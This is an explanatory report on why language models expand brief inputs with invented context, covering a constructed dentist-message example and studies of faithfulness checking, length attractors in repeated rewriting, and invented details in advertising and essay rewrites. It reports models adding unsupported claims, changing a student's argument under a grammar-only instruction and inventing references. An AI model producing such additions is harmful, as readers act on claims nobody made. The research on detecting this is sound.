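# Why language models may treat brief inputs as incomplete and expand them with invented context

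## What does it mean for a model to add to a short text?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word comes next. People use them to tidy emails, turn notes into messages and shorten articles. When the text a person supplies is very short, the model often returns a longer one, which may contain reasons, times or feelings that the person never mentioned. Saying that the model treats a brief input as unfinished is a reasonable description of this behaviour, but it is only one of several hypotheses about what happens inside the model.

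Developers first train a *base model* on a very large body of text. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual objective: training raises the sum, over all positions t, of log P(y<sub>t</sub> | y<sub><t</sub>, x), the log-probability of each next token (a word or word fragment) given the tokens before it and any input x. A base model continues text and may or may not do what a user asks. *Instruction tuning* trains the same model further on requests paired with suitable responses. *Preference training* then rewards the outputs that human or automated raters prefer.

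### A message about a dentist

The following example is constructed; no model produced it. A parent types "Dentist moved to Thursday. Can you get Sam?" and asks an assistant to turn it into a polite message. The assistant returns:

> Hi! I hope you're having a good week so far. The clinic has moved my dentist appointment to Thursday afternoon because of a scheduling conflict. Would you be able to pick Sam up from school that day? Thanks so much!

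The *source text* is the text a user gives a model to edit, expand or summarise. The *length ratio* is the number of words in the output divided by the number in the source text. If the source text has 8 words and the output has 40, the ratio is 5. Any ratio above 1 means the output is longer than the source text.

We can see what the model added by splitting both texts into *claims*, statements that someone could check one at a time. The output contains ten claims, while the source text contains two: that the dentist appointment has moved to Thursday, and that the writer is asking the reader to get Sam.

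| Claim in the output | Relation to the source text |
|---|---|
| The dentist appointment has moved to Thursday | Stated |
| The writer is asking the reader to get Sam | Stated |
| Sam needs collecting on Thursday | Implied |
| The writer hopes the reader's week is going well | Courtesy |
| The writer is grateful | Courtesy |
| The appointment is the writer's own | Invented |
| The appointment is in the afternoon | Invented |
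| The clinic made the change | Invented |
| The reason was a scheduling conflict | Invented |
| Sam will be at school | Invented |

Seven of the ten claims are *added content*, meaning that the source text neither states nor implies them. Two of those are courtesies that nobody would act on. The other five are *invented content*, which is added content about the particular case (a name, a reason, an event, a figure) that the model had no basis for. An output is *faithful* when the source text supports every claim in it, so this one is not.

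Most of the five additions look harmless, but "my" is a concern because the source text doesn't say whose appointment it is. If it is Sam's, "get Sam" may mean fetching Sam for the dentist, and someone following the polite version would run the wrong errand. What counts as "implied" is also a matter of judgement. Most readers would infer from the adjacent sentences that Sam needs collecting on Thursday, but a strict reader could call that a sixth invention.

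### Words, claims and invented claims

A model can lengthen a text without adding any claims to it. For example, it could expand the eight-word message "Dentist moved to Thursday. Can you get Sam?" to "The dentist appointment has moved and will now take place on Thursday instead. Would it be possible for you to go and get Sam?" This version has 24 words, three times as many as the original, but adds no information. "Dentist moved to Thursday at 3. Can you get Sam?" has only 1.25 times as many words as the original, but it includes an invented time, which could do more damage than all of the padding in the longer version.

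Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, produced this kind of padding on a large scale by instructing a language model to rewrite passages at 1.5 to 5 times their length without adding, removing or contradicting any fact. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, which is roughly the ratio of the dentist message, with in principle no new claims. In practice, the instruction is hard to follow. In one of Adeola's examples, a woman receives birthday greetings from people she befriended through a game, and the rewrite adds that she is "pleasantly surprised" by the greetings.

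Not every added claim is an invention. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), 11 annotators marked unsupported passages in summaries by ten models. They labelled an addition *benign* if general knowledge or common sense supported it and a reader would accept it, *unwanted* if it was clearly a fault, and *questionable* if people might reasonably disagree. A claim can also be true but unfaithful to the source, as when a summary calls water odourless but the source describes it as having a smell.

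The results depend heavily on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted additions were counted, with 49% of its summaries affected, but tied for seventh when all three labels were counted, with 84%. These rates are high because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. The annotators agreed fairly well on the clear cases, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the score was only 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate category. For a private message, the benign category is probably small, because general knowledge can rarely support details such as whose dentist is meant.

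### What the user asked for and what the task needs

*Requested expansion* follows an instruction such as "elaborate on this"; *unrequested expansion* happens during a task that did not call for it, such as "improve" or "rephrase". In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models student essays with five kinds of instruction: correct the grammar, make minimal edits, revise generally, complete the essay, or expand it. A longer text complies with the last two instructions but is harder to justify when the model was asked to correct the grammar.

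In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, Claude Haiku had instructions to correct only grammar, but it turned a student's 32 words on self-driving cars into 47. The new version included a claim that tension would last until production costs fall, and it reversed the student's comparison of benefits and drawbacks. The model also had an expert's comments on the essay, which may have prompted part of the change.

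A request to elaborate on a short text does not provide the facts needed to do so. For example, a user may ask a model to write forty words about a dentist appointment that was moved, but the model may have no information about why it was moved.

An *underspecified input* lacks information that the task needs, and a short input can be mistaken for one. Whether an input is underspecified depends on the task. The eight words about Sam are complete if the task is to fix the spelling, and probably complete for the person who receives them, who knows where Sam is. They are underspecified if the task is to write a formal letter to Sam's school, which would need a surname and a time. A 600-word complaint to a shop can also be underspecified if it omits the order number. How models handle missing information is therefore a separate question from how they handle short texts.

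### How researchers detect additions

Word counts are exact and easy to compute, but they don't measure what a text claims. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), a model reworded 80 passages that each already contained one deliberately altered claim, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" where the original had "roughly". The median rewrite was 99% as long as its source, so a word count would not have exposed the altered claims. The ratio of new length to old is also sensitive to small additions when the text is very short. Adding "Hi" and "Thanks" to an eight-word message gives a ratio of 1.25, while adding them to a 200-word letter gives 1.01.

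Entailment tests detect additions more directly. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes the task as deciding whether the truth of one text, the hypothesis, follows from the truth of another, the premise. Typical answers are entailment, contradiction and neutral. To find additions, one uses the source text as the premise and each claim in the output as a hypothesis. "The writer is asking the reader to get Sam" should be labeled entailment. "The clinic had a scheduling conflict" should be labeled neutral, but so should any courtesy or true remark about the world, so the test finds additions but doesn't distinguish between kinds of addition.

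Both human annotators and models make errors when they apply the test. Annotators tend to accept a hypothesis that adds only a little to the premise, according to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), which gives the example of a sentence that adds "said in the report" when the premise mentions no report. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes models relying too much on whether the hypothesis matches facts they remember from training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges tend to side with their stored knowledge when it conflicts with a supplied reference answer. This weakness should matter more for additions of general knowledge than for additions about Sam's whereabouts, because models have no stored knowledge of where Sam is.

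Checking claim by claim gives a more detailed result, but it requires deciding what counts as one claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several ways of splitting the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different support scores. Very small claims also lose their context, a trade-off that *The Warrant Gap* (2026) discusses. For example, "Sam will be there" is easy to isolate but can't be checked without that context. In *HalluHard* (2026), the automatic judge extracted more claims than people did, and one human checker required the claim's specific wording to appear in the source while the other accepted a paraphrase. Another analyst might well find eight claims in the dentist message, or thirteen, so counts are comparable only when they come from the same method.

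Automatic checkers still miss many unsupported claims. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checker sold by their own company on 29,320 claims that people had labelled. The best systems reached about 79.5% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Two commercial models working alone accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. At that rate, one or two of the five inventions in the dentist message would go undetected. Scores were slightly higher for source documents under 200 words, but that is the shortest band reported, so there is no separate score for texts as short as eight words.

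A single verdict on a whole text is worse still, because people can overlook one bad sentence among good ones. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's whole-summary labels in four benchmarks with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five models. By the strict definition, a summary's label should follow its worst sentence. In two benchmarks, the labels followed the average sentence more closely than the worst one for all five models, and in the other two they did so for three of the five. The researchers then checked by hand 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

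Rewording can similarly distract models used as judges. Kaliutau showed four models each altered claim twice, once in an otherwise unchanged passage and once with the rest of the passage reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 otherwise unchanged passages and 60 of 77 reworded ones. Wrong approvals also rose for the other three models, and the increases ranged from 23 to 60 percentage points. Some of this may reflect other small, unintended changes in meaning, since a review of 24 rewrites found possible ones in 20. But users also get a reworded passage when they ask a model to make a message polite. Giving DeepSeek a short checklist of things to compare, including frequency, scope and certainty, cut its wrong approvals to 1 of 78.

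The remaining common method is embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Embedding similarity detects small inventions poorly. Adeola gave one small embedding model 8,327 passages, each with a longer faithful rewrite and a near-copy in which one fact was wrong. The model placed the near-copy closer to the original 99.58% of the time. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences that differ only in "may" and "may very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

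Text length also affects embedding similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and computed how similar they were to one another. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under one embedding model and from 0.452 to 0.612 under a second, but stayed nearly flat under a third. The study compared comments with each other, not outputs with their sources, but its result is a reason for caution wherever the texts differ in length. Abdulhai and colleagues rely partly on embedding distances for their finding that models shift the meaning of essays, but their printed examples of altered conclusions are more persuasive.

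### The 2023 text-expansion benchmark

Researchers studied lengthening a text on request as a separate task before it became a routine use of chat assistants. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Text Expansion*, defined it narrowly as inserting modifiers into a plain sentence to make it more vivid, while leaving the rest unchanged. The English test pairs they assessed were short, averaging about 14 tokens before expansion and 25 after.

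Two of their scores deserve explanation. *Fidelity* is the share of expansions that keep every token of the source text in its original order. *Info-Gain* measures whether the inserted words are specific to the sentence or would fit anywhere:

Info-Gain = (Inherent-PPL ÷ Infill-PPL) × Diff-Distinct

PPL stands for perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Inherent-PPL is the perplexity of the source text alone, and Infill-PPL is its perplexity when the model is given the inserted words and has to recover the source text around them. Diff-Distinct penalises insertions that merely repeat the source. In "my favorite sport is basketball", inserting "as you know" gives almost no clue to the rest of the sentence, whereas "besides tennis" and "i'm a huge fan" give a good one, so they score higher. They are also inventions in the sense used above, since the person never mentioned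 tennis or being a fan. A score designed to favour informative expansion will also favour invented detail, because the formula has no term for whether the detail is true.

Chen and colleagues also tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), giving it worked examples and an instruction to preserve the original. It tended to rewrite the whole text, and only 2.4% of its English expansions and 34.3% of its Chinese ones passed the fidelity test. Yet its English expansions scored 96.9% on entailment, above the 94.8% for the human-edited references.

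The two results are compatible. Fidelity fails as soon as one word changes, so a low score is evidence of rewording but little evidence of a change in meaning. The entailment test checked whether the expansion still implied the source text. An expansion of the dentist message would do well on that test even with an invented clinic, as long as it kept Thursday and Sam. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify facts, and they report no Info-Gain for ChatGPT because too few of its expansions kept the source text intact for the formula to apply.

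## Do models lengthen short texts more than long ones?

In the most direct comparison so far, language models lengthened short texts and shortened long ones. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve argumentative texts and compared each result with its original on 57 measures, including length. They did not ask for longer texts.

The longest source texts were student essays in three successive drafts, with 86 essays per draft. A separate collection held 402 student essays. The shortest texts were arguments from the Microtexts corpus, 89 in English and 89 in German. Each has about four sentences, or roughly 75 words in English.

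Huber and Niklaus started with six models but dropped two small ones whose output was very short and barely legible. The remaining four, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, OLMo 7B and two sizes of Phi-3, are now several generations old. The researchers tried five ways of prompting, and the main results come from the simplest. It names the topic, tells the model to return only an improved argument, and gives three demonstrations taken from revised student essays. The more elaborate methods had the model, for example, plan its approach or correct another model's attempt. One of them also told the model to keep the length similar, which would suppress the lengthening examined here.

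The table gives average lengths in characters for Llama 3.1 with the simplest prompt.

| Source texts | Number of texts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays, third drafts | 86 | 4,075 | 2,551 | −37% |
| Student essays, second drafts | 86 | 3,464 | 2,512 | −27% |
| Student essays, first drafts | 86 | 3,128 | 2,348 | −25% |
| Other student essays | 402 | 1,920 | 1,830 | −5% |
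| Microtexts | 178 | 472 | 662 | +40% |

Huber and Niklaus present these percentages as averages over models, but they are identical to the figures for Llama 3.1 alone, so it is safer to read them as results for that one model. The correlation of about 0.84 that they report between original and improved length may also come from Llama 3.1 alone. They describe it as covering four models, but the overall averages printed beside it (2,116 characters before, 1,779 after) exactly match Llama 3.1's results.

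The correlation is also easy to misread. It means that longer source texts usually led to longer outputs, and it would be 1 whether a model doubled every text or halved every text. The evidence that short and long texts changed length differently is in the averages.

### Longer sentences, few new ones

Character counts probably overstate the growth in words, because the model also chose longer words. Letters in the Microtexts rose by 47% and average word length by 18%, which together imply a word-count ratio near 1.25. But words of one to three syllables, which make up most of any ordinary text, rose by 62%, which doesn't fit that estimate. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.6.

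Almost all of the growth came from existing sentences becoming longer. Huber and Niklaus used software to match original sentences with rewritten ones and found 0.05 added sentences per Microtext, or about nine in all 178 texts. Words per sentence rose by 30%, and adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "because" or "although", rose by 70%. Cases of one part of a text elaborating on another, also identified by software, rose by 55%. In the three sets of student drafts, such cases fell by 26 to 35%.

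A low count of added sentences is weak evidence that a model added nothing, because the matching software treats a sentence with a new clause as reworded rather than added. In the dentist message from the previous section, "because of a scheduling conflict" would not be counted as an addition. Huber and Niklaus didn't check whether the new clauses contained new claims, but they did find invented references when they read a small sample manually.

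The researchers suggest that the models were adding detail to improve quality, and that they seemed to consider the Microtexts too short. This is conjecture, because the study measured the models' output and did not test how a model assesses the text it receives. The researchers also conclude that the models show no preference for texts of a certain length, based on how strongly various kinds of edit varied with length. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a 40% rise at one end of the range and a 37% fall at the other.

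### What else differed between the texts

The Microtexts differ from the essays in more than length. They are a different genre, half of them are in German, and a four-sentence argument leaves out things that a full essay has room for, such as background and replies to objections. The study's design can't show whether a model expands the Microtexts because they are short, because they are sparse, or because the word "argument" in the prompt leads it to write something more like an essay.

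The three sets of drafts come closer to a fair test, since they are versions of the same essays. Students lengthened their essays at each revision, and third drafts were 30% longer than first drafts. Llama 3.1 cut the essays to roughly 2,350 to 2,550 characters whichever draft it received, so its versions of the third drafts were only 9% longer than its versions of the first. This fits the idea that output length depends only weakly on input length, at least for long texts. But later drafts were presumably also better, and a technical limit on output length would produce the same pattern. The comparison also includes no short texts.

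No study found for this report varies length alone. A suitable study would give a model the same instruction for complete messages on the same subject at, say, 10, 40 and 160 words. Truncating long texts, as Liu and Shu did with Reddit comments, would not work because the shortened texts would actually be incomplete.

### A fixed addition and a proportional one

Some arithmetic helps in interpreting these results. Suppose that the length of a rewrite follows a straight line:

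output = a + b × input

Here a is a fixed number of words that the model adds to any text, such as a greeting and a sign-off, and b is the number of words it writes for each word of the source text. Dividing both sides by the input gives the length ratio:

length ratio = b + a ÷ input

As the input grows, a ÷ input shrinks, so the ratio falls towards b. The next table uses made-up values, a = 30 words and b = 0.8.

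| Words in | Words out | Words added | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | +28 | 4.55 |
| 20 | 46 | +26 | 2.30 |
| 75 | 90 | +15 | 1.20 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 270 | −30 | 0.90 |
| 600 | 510 | −90 | 0.85 |

The same rule lengthens texts under 150 words and shortens longer ones, without checking whether a text is complete. So even a clear finding that models lengthen short texts and shorten long ones would not show that they treat short texts as unfinished. That would require separate evidence about the cause.

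If b is 1, the model adds the same number of words to every text, so short texts seem to expand more when the change is measured as a percentage, as with the "Hi" and "Thanks" in the previous section. In *CLEAR*, the absolute change also differed between short and long texts. The average Microtext gained 190 characters, while the other student essays lost 89 on average and the third drafts lost about 1,520. A fixed addition alone can't explain this, because it would make every text longer.

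Averaging percentages can also mislead. In the table above, the 20-word text grew by 130% and the 300-word text shrank by 10%, an average rise of 60%. Yet the two texts together went from 320 words to 316, a fall of about 1%. Both figures are correct, but a study that reports only one can give nearly opposite impressions depending on which it chooses, especially when a collection mixes short and long texts.

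Cutting a text's length by a given percentage does not necessarily cut reading time by the same percentage, either. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 pairs of human and model texts and found that the more a model had shortened a text, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise. The longer words in *CLEAR*'s rewrites would probably have a similar effect. The 496-pair comparison looks at how much the texts shrank, so it provides no evidence on whether short source texts fare differently.

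The most informative way to present data on how much models lengthen texts is to plot output length against input length. Plotting the ratio of output length to input length against input length puts the input on both axes, so the curve will slope downward whenever a model adds even a small, fixed number of words to every text.

### Fitting the line to the evidence

A straight line through the five pairs of averages in *CLEAR* gives roughly

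output = 577 + 0.54 × input

in characters. It crosses the point where output equals input at about 1,250 characters, or around 200 English words. On this estimate, Llama 3.1 would lengthen arguments shorter than that and cut longer ones.

The estimate is rough. Five averages can't show how individual texts behaved, and no collection falls between 472 and 1,920 characters, the range where growth changes to shrinkage. The line predicts 831 characters for the Microtexts, where the actual average was 662. It is also too high for the third drafts and too low for the other essays. A curve that starts steep and then flattens would fit better. Average output rose by about 0.8 characters per extra character of input between the Microtexts and the other essays, but by only about 0.2 between the first and third drafts. Extending any of these lines down to an eight-word message would be guesswork.

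In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models write Chinese texts from instructions and fitted lines relating output length to input length. When the instructions included detailed guidance, each extra unit of input went with 1.4 extra units of output. When they gave only a topic and a one-sentence summary, the slope was 6.1. Because both slopes are above 1, they might at first seem to suggest, contrary to the earlier slopes, that longer inputs lead to more expansion.

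These slopes are not direct evidence about rewriting, because the models received instructions that included an approximate word count, with no source text to improve. The researchers also produced the instructions by working backwards from finished human texts, so a longer original could have led to both longer instructions and a higher word count. Input length accounted for only about 10% and 6% of the variation in output length (correlations of 0.32 and 0.25).

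A slope equals the ratio of output length to input length only if the line passes through the origin, but Feng and colleagues interpret the slopes as the rate at which input converts into output. Their shorter instructions for creative writing averaged 89 characters and the matching human texts averaged 1,726, a ratio of about 19. A model that met the stated target would also have a ratio of about 19, three times the slope.

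### What happens when models rewrite a text repeatedly

If a model lengthens short texts and shortens long ones, feeding its output back in should bring both towards the same length. In the straight-line formula, the length stops changing when output equals input. Calling that length L gives L = a + bL, and therefore

L = a ÷ (1 − b)

With a = 30 and b = 0.8, L is 150 words. Each rewrite leaves a text 80% as far from L as it was before. A 20-word text would grow to 46, 67 and then 83 words, reaching 136 after ten rewrites. A 300-word text would shrink to 270, 246 and then 227 words, reaching 166 after ten. Both texts move towards L, which is called an attractor. An attractor exists only if b is between −1 and 1. If b is 1 and a is above 0, the text grows by the same amount with every rewrite and never settles.

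Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors of this kind. They gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They tested six models on three tasks: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, and continuing it. The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, and five of the news articles were included to cover a range of lengths. Each text was run five times, giving 100 chains for each combination of model and task.

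To estimate an attractor, the researchers fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length in characters, from the same property of the starting text:

final = I + s × initial

They take I ÷ (1 − s) as the attractor's position and 1 − s as its strength. If the starting length doesn't affect the final length, s is 0 and the strength is 1. If long texts stay long and short ones stay short, s is close to 1 and the strength is close to 0.

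The algebra is the same as before, but s now describes all 50 steps together. If every step followed the same straight line, s would equal b to the 50th power. With b = 0.8, that is about 0.00001, so every chain would end at practically the same length. An attractor strength of 0.5 would correspond to a b of about 0.986 per step, so a single rewrite would close little more than 1% of the gap. A clear attractor after 50 steps can therefore have almost no visible effect in one edit, and most people ask for only one or two.

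Perez and colleagues found that s stayed between −1 and 1 for every combination of model, task and property, so the formula always yields an attractor. This result alone is weak, because an s of 0.95 would also qualify. The attractors' strengths are more informative. Length had clearly weaker attractors than toxicity, which fell to near zero in almost every chain. The difference in strength was probably between 0.24 and 0.47 on the scale from 0 to 1. Length also appeared to have weaker attractors than positivity and reading difficulty, but the evidence for those differences was not quite conclusive.

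On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made the texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B made them longer. So language models don't all lengthen texts, even when the instructions and source texts are identical. These averages also don't show whether the short texts grew, since a model can lengthen the shortest texts while reducing the average length.

A model can add a claim to a text even while shortening it. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 rephrased an angry comment 50 times in succession, reducing it from about 150 words to 48. The comment was addressed to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. The final version accuses that person of lacking empathy, which the original never mentions.

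### The effects of task, temperature and instruction tuning

Across all four properties combined, attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. This is partly because a model asked to continue a text returned only the continuation, so nothing tied its length to that of the original. Mistral 7B sometimes filled its continuations with long runs of hashtags, which the researchers removed before the main analysis.

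Perez and colleagues suspected that freedom was the underlying factor, and tested this by asking Llama 3 8B to write a new text with changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom went with stronger attractors for toxicity, positivity and difficulty, but not for length. They think models interpret "minor changes" as minor changes in meaning. If so, asking for minor changes to a short message does little to limit how long it becomes.

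Raising a model's temperature setting makes its choice of words more random. In tests with Llama 3 8B, this strengthened the attractors for the rephrasing and inspiration tasks, but not for the continuation task. The researchers suggest that randomness adds more freedom to a tightly constrained task than to one that is already open-ended.

In a comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, the tuned versions had attractors at shorter lengths. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that instruction tuning makes models wordy. However, two models are a small sample, and a base model that ignores the instruction may just keep writing.

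### Chains that shrink, and texts that stay put

Changing the instruction can move the attractor a long way. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash to run a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 chains of 100 steps each. The text shrank to about 50 words on average. Of the 26 facts and phrases they tracked, fewer than nine survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

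The result need not contradict *CLEAR*, because each copy of the model was instructed to share the important parts with the next. Selecting the important parts 100 times should produce a short text. In the formula, this instruction lowers a and b, which lowers the length at which the text settles. The same model can therefore settle at quite different lengths under an "improve" instruction and a "share the important parts" instruction.

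A single article can't establish an attractor for length either, because every chain began at 195 words. Showing that texts settle at about 50 words would also require texts that start at 20 words and grow. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran this kind of test for assertiveness. They wrote ten texts of 55 to 60 words on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to extremely assertive, and rated them from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the gap between the most and least assertive had narrowed from 4.81 points to 0.60. The hesitant texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones less so, which is much better evidence of an attractor than a decline from one starting point.

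Models can also add material in chains whose instruction asks only for the important parts. In another of their experiments, the source text was a discussion of data privacy without any lists, but by the end of the chains, the texts contained an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted lists.

Texts changed far less when the instruction was strict. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference over ten rounds. The prompt asked for clearer and more concise writing, but prohibited new information and told the model to leave good sentences alone. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% did, and small wording changes continued for longer.

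Wu and colleagues measured change by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. In the first round at temperature zero, the average was 0.059. A text can't gain or lose more characters than the number of edits, so length changed by at most about 6% on average in that round. Llama 3.1's edits to the Microtexts averaged 408 characters, against an average final length of 662, which gives a score of roughly 0.6, about ten times as high. The models and texts differed as well as the prompts, so the gap can't all be attributed to the strict wording.

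Wu and colleagues describe the abstracts as relaxing towards an equilibrium that the model prefers, but for length this goes further than their evidence. They tracked how soon the word count settled, which doesn't show whether long and short abstracts became closer in length. An attractor requires texts of different lengths to approach a common length. If a model left every text at its original length (a = 0 and b = 1), every length would be stable and there would be no attractor.

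A text can keep its length while its content changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one example, translated through Thai, a 25-word sentence is about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the sentence still has 25 words, a length ratio of 1, but it describes a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

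Most of the experiments involved translation, which introduces errors that editing within one language would not. Mohamed and colleagues also had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news texts, and facts were lost there too. For translation between English and French, they tested whether a lower temperature or a stricter prompt would help. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Of three prompts tested on 30 texts, the strictest, which prohibited adding, omitting or modifying any detail, preserved more facts than the other two. The study didn't measure length, so it can't show whether such a prompt would also have kept a short text short.

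## How much of the added material is invented?

Researchers have rarely counted the invented claims in expansions of message-length texts, and the length of an addition alone doesn't show how much of it is invented. The closest evidence comes from studies of advertising ideas, student essays, résumés, and summaries of stories and articles.

### Shrinking advertisements and expanding them again

In the dentist example, the model made up a scheduling conflict, but we can't compare it with the real reason because nobody wrote that down. Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* by starting from fuller texts. They took 1,045 advertising ideas from the database of the 55mv Research Lab, where most of the team work, and had six models cut each idea to one or two sentences. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and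 Claude Sonnet 4. Each model then expanded the short versions in three steps, with each step building on the previous step's output. The last step aimed for the length of the original, which the model never saw during the expansion.

Comparing the expanded version with the original shows whether the model restored details that the idea used to have or replaced them with details that would suit almost any advertisement. Someone who has only the short version cannot easily tell the difference.

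The original idea for VitaFresh Organic Produce, for example, divides people into those who eat to live and those who live to eat, and addresses the second group. The short version was "VitaFresh Organic Produce: Made for those who live to eat." By the last step, those 10 words had grown to 77, but the contrast between the two kinds of people had not returned. The final version instead describes an orchard at dawn, with "dew glistening on sun-kissed fruit". The first step recovered one phrase from the original, "savour every bite", but that is a very predictable phrase to use about people who love food.

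Keon and colleagues scored similarity by comparing the words in the two texts, giving extra weight to distinctive words. A score of 1 means the texts use the same words in the same proportions. The table gives average similarity to the original at three points. The last column comes from a second version of the experiment, in which the model also received a few cues from the original.

| Model | One or two sentences | Expanded to full length | Expanded with cues |
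|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 main | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

By two measures, the added text recovered almost nothing of the original. On the first, the full-length text from five of the six models was no closer to the original than the one or two sentences it was expanded from. The second, METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, averaged 0.155 across the six models before expansion and 0.158 after.

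Both scores depend on word choice, so an expansion that recovered an idea in different words would score too low. The study also has no score for two unrelated advertisements, which would show how low a similarity of 0.27 is, and no expansions by people. A human copywriter might do no better. In another of the ideas, people disguised as trees startle passers-by near cars, to show that car sensors notice what drivers miss. Nobody could work out the tree disguises from the short version, "Car sensors detect what you can't see". We should therefore expect low similarity from any writer, and what the models wrote instead is more interesting.

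They wrote with a wider vocabulary than the originals. Keon and colleagues measured this by entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) log<sub>2</sub> p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of a text's words that are the word w. The originals averaged 5.31 bits, the same as a text that uses about 40 different words equally often. The full-length expansions averaged between 5.60 and 6.20 bits, depending on the model, which corresponds to roughly 49 to 74 equally frequent words. Part of this gap is probably because the originals are working notes that repeat words. The VitaFresh idea, for example, uses "people" seven times in 103 words.

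Nearly all the phrasing was new as well. On a scale where 1 means two texts share no run of four words, the expansions scored 0.99 or 1.00. This is a weak result, since the models could hardly have copied an original they couldn't see.

Comparing the expansions with one another gives better evidence that the additions were generic. Phrases such as "whisper secrets" and "endless possibilities" recurred in advertisements for very different products. In a random sample of 100 expansions, 71% of the new ideas were metaphors. Keon and colleagues interpret this as what models do when unconstrained, but the models may have been following instructions. The researchers requested "surprising or expressive details" and "vivid storytelling" in the last step of the prompt for the version with cues, which they describe as mirroring the plain one.

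### Giving the model a few cues

In the second version, the model also received three or four short phrases from the original, each no longer than ten words. For a film about free-range chickens, the phrases covered birdsong, the wind in the trees and the closing slogan. The model included one or two of them at the first step, more at the second and all of them by the last.

Similarity rose for every model (last column of the table). Some of the gain comes from the setup, as Keon and colleagues acknowledge, because the cues contain words from the original and the prompt told the model to preserve their meaning. New ideas also became more varied, with fewer metaphors and more emotional, visual and slogan-like elements.

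But similarity fell for all six models between the second step and the last, from an average of 0.40 to about 0.37, even though the models were using more of the cues by then. The extra length evidently diluted the cues. The final chicken text keeps the slogan's idea and the birdsong, but each chicken is now "a feathered troubadour". Someone who gives a model three facts and asks for a long message will probably get the three facts intact with a good deal of filler around them.

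Keon and colleagues measured creativity in advertising and didn't check whether any added claim was true. The question makes little sense for much of the material, such as the dawn scene, whose orchard isn't real. Other additions would matter if a company printed them. One idea mentions stock cubes that are "full of flavour" without naming any ingredients, but GPT-OSS-120B's expansion lists smoky paprika and bright basil, which a shopper would read as facts about the product.

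### Invented references in improved essays

Invented details are less likely to be harmless in an essay than in an advertisement. Huber and Niklaus, whose models lengthened short arguments and shortened long ones, also read ten of Llama 3.1's rewrites from each collection alongside the originals. When the original included references, the model made up more. It could not look anything up and had been told only to improve the argument.

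Huber and Niklaus don't report how many references the model invented or whether any appeared in the very short texts, so we know that it invented references but little about how often. The invented references count against their conclusion that the rewrites left the meaning unchanged, because adding a reference adds a claim that a particular source exists and supports the point, and a reader may look for that source.

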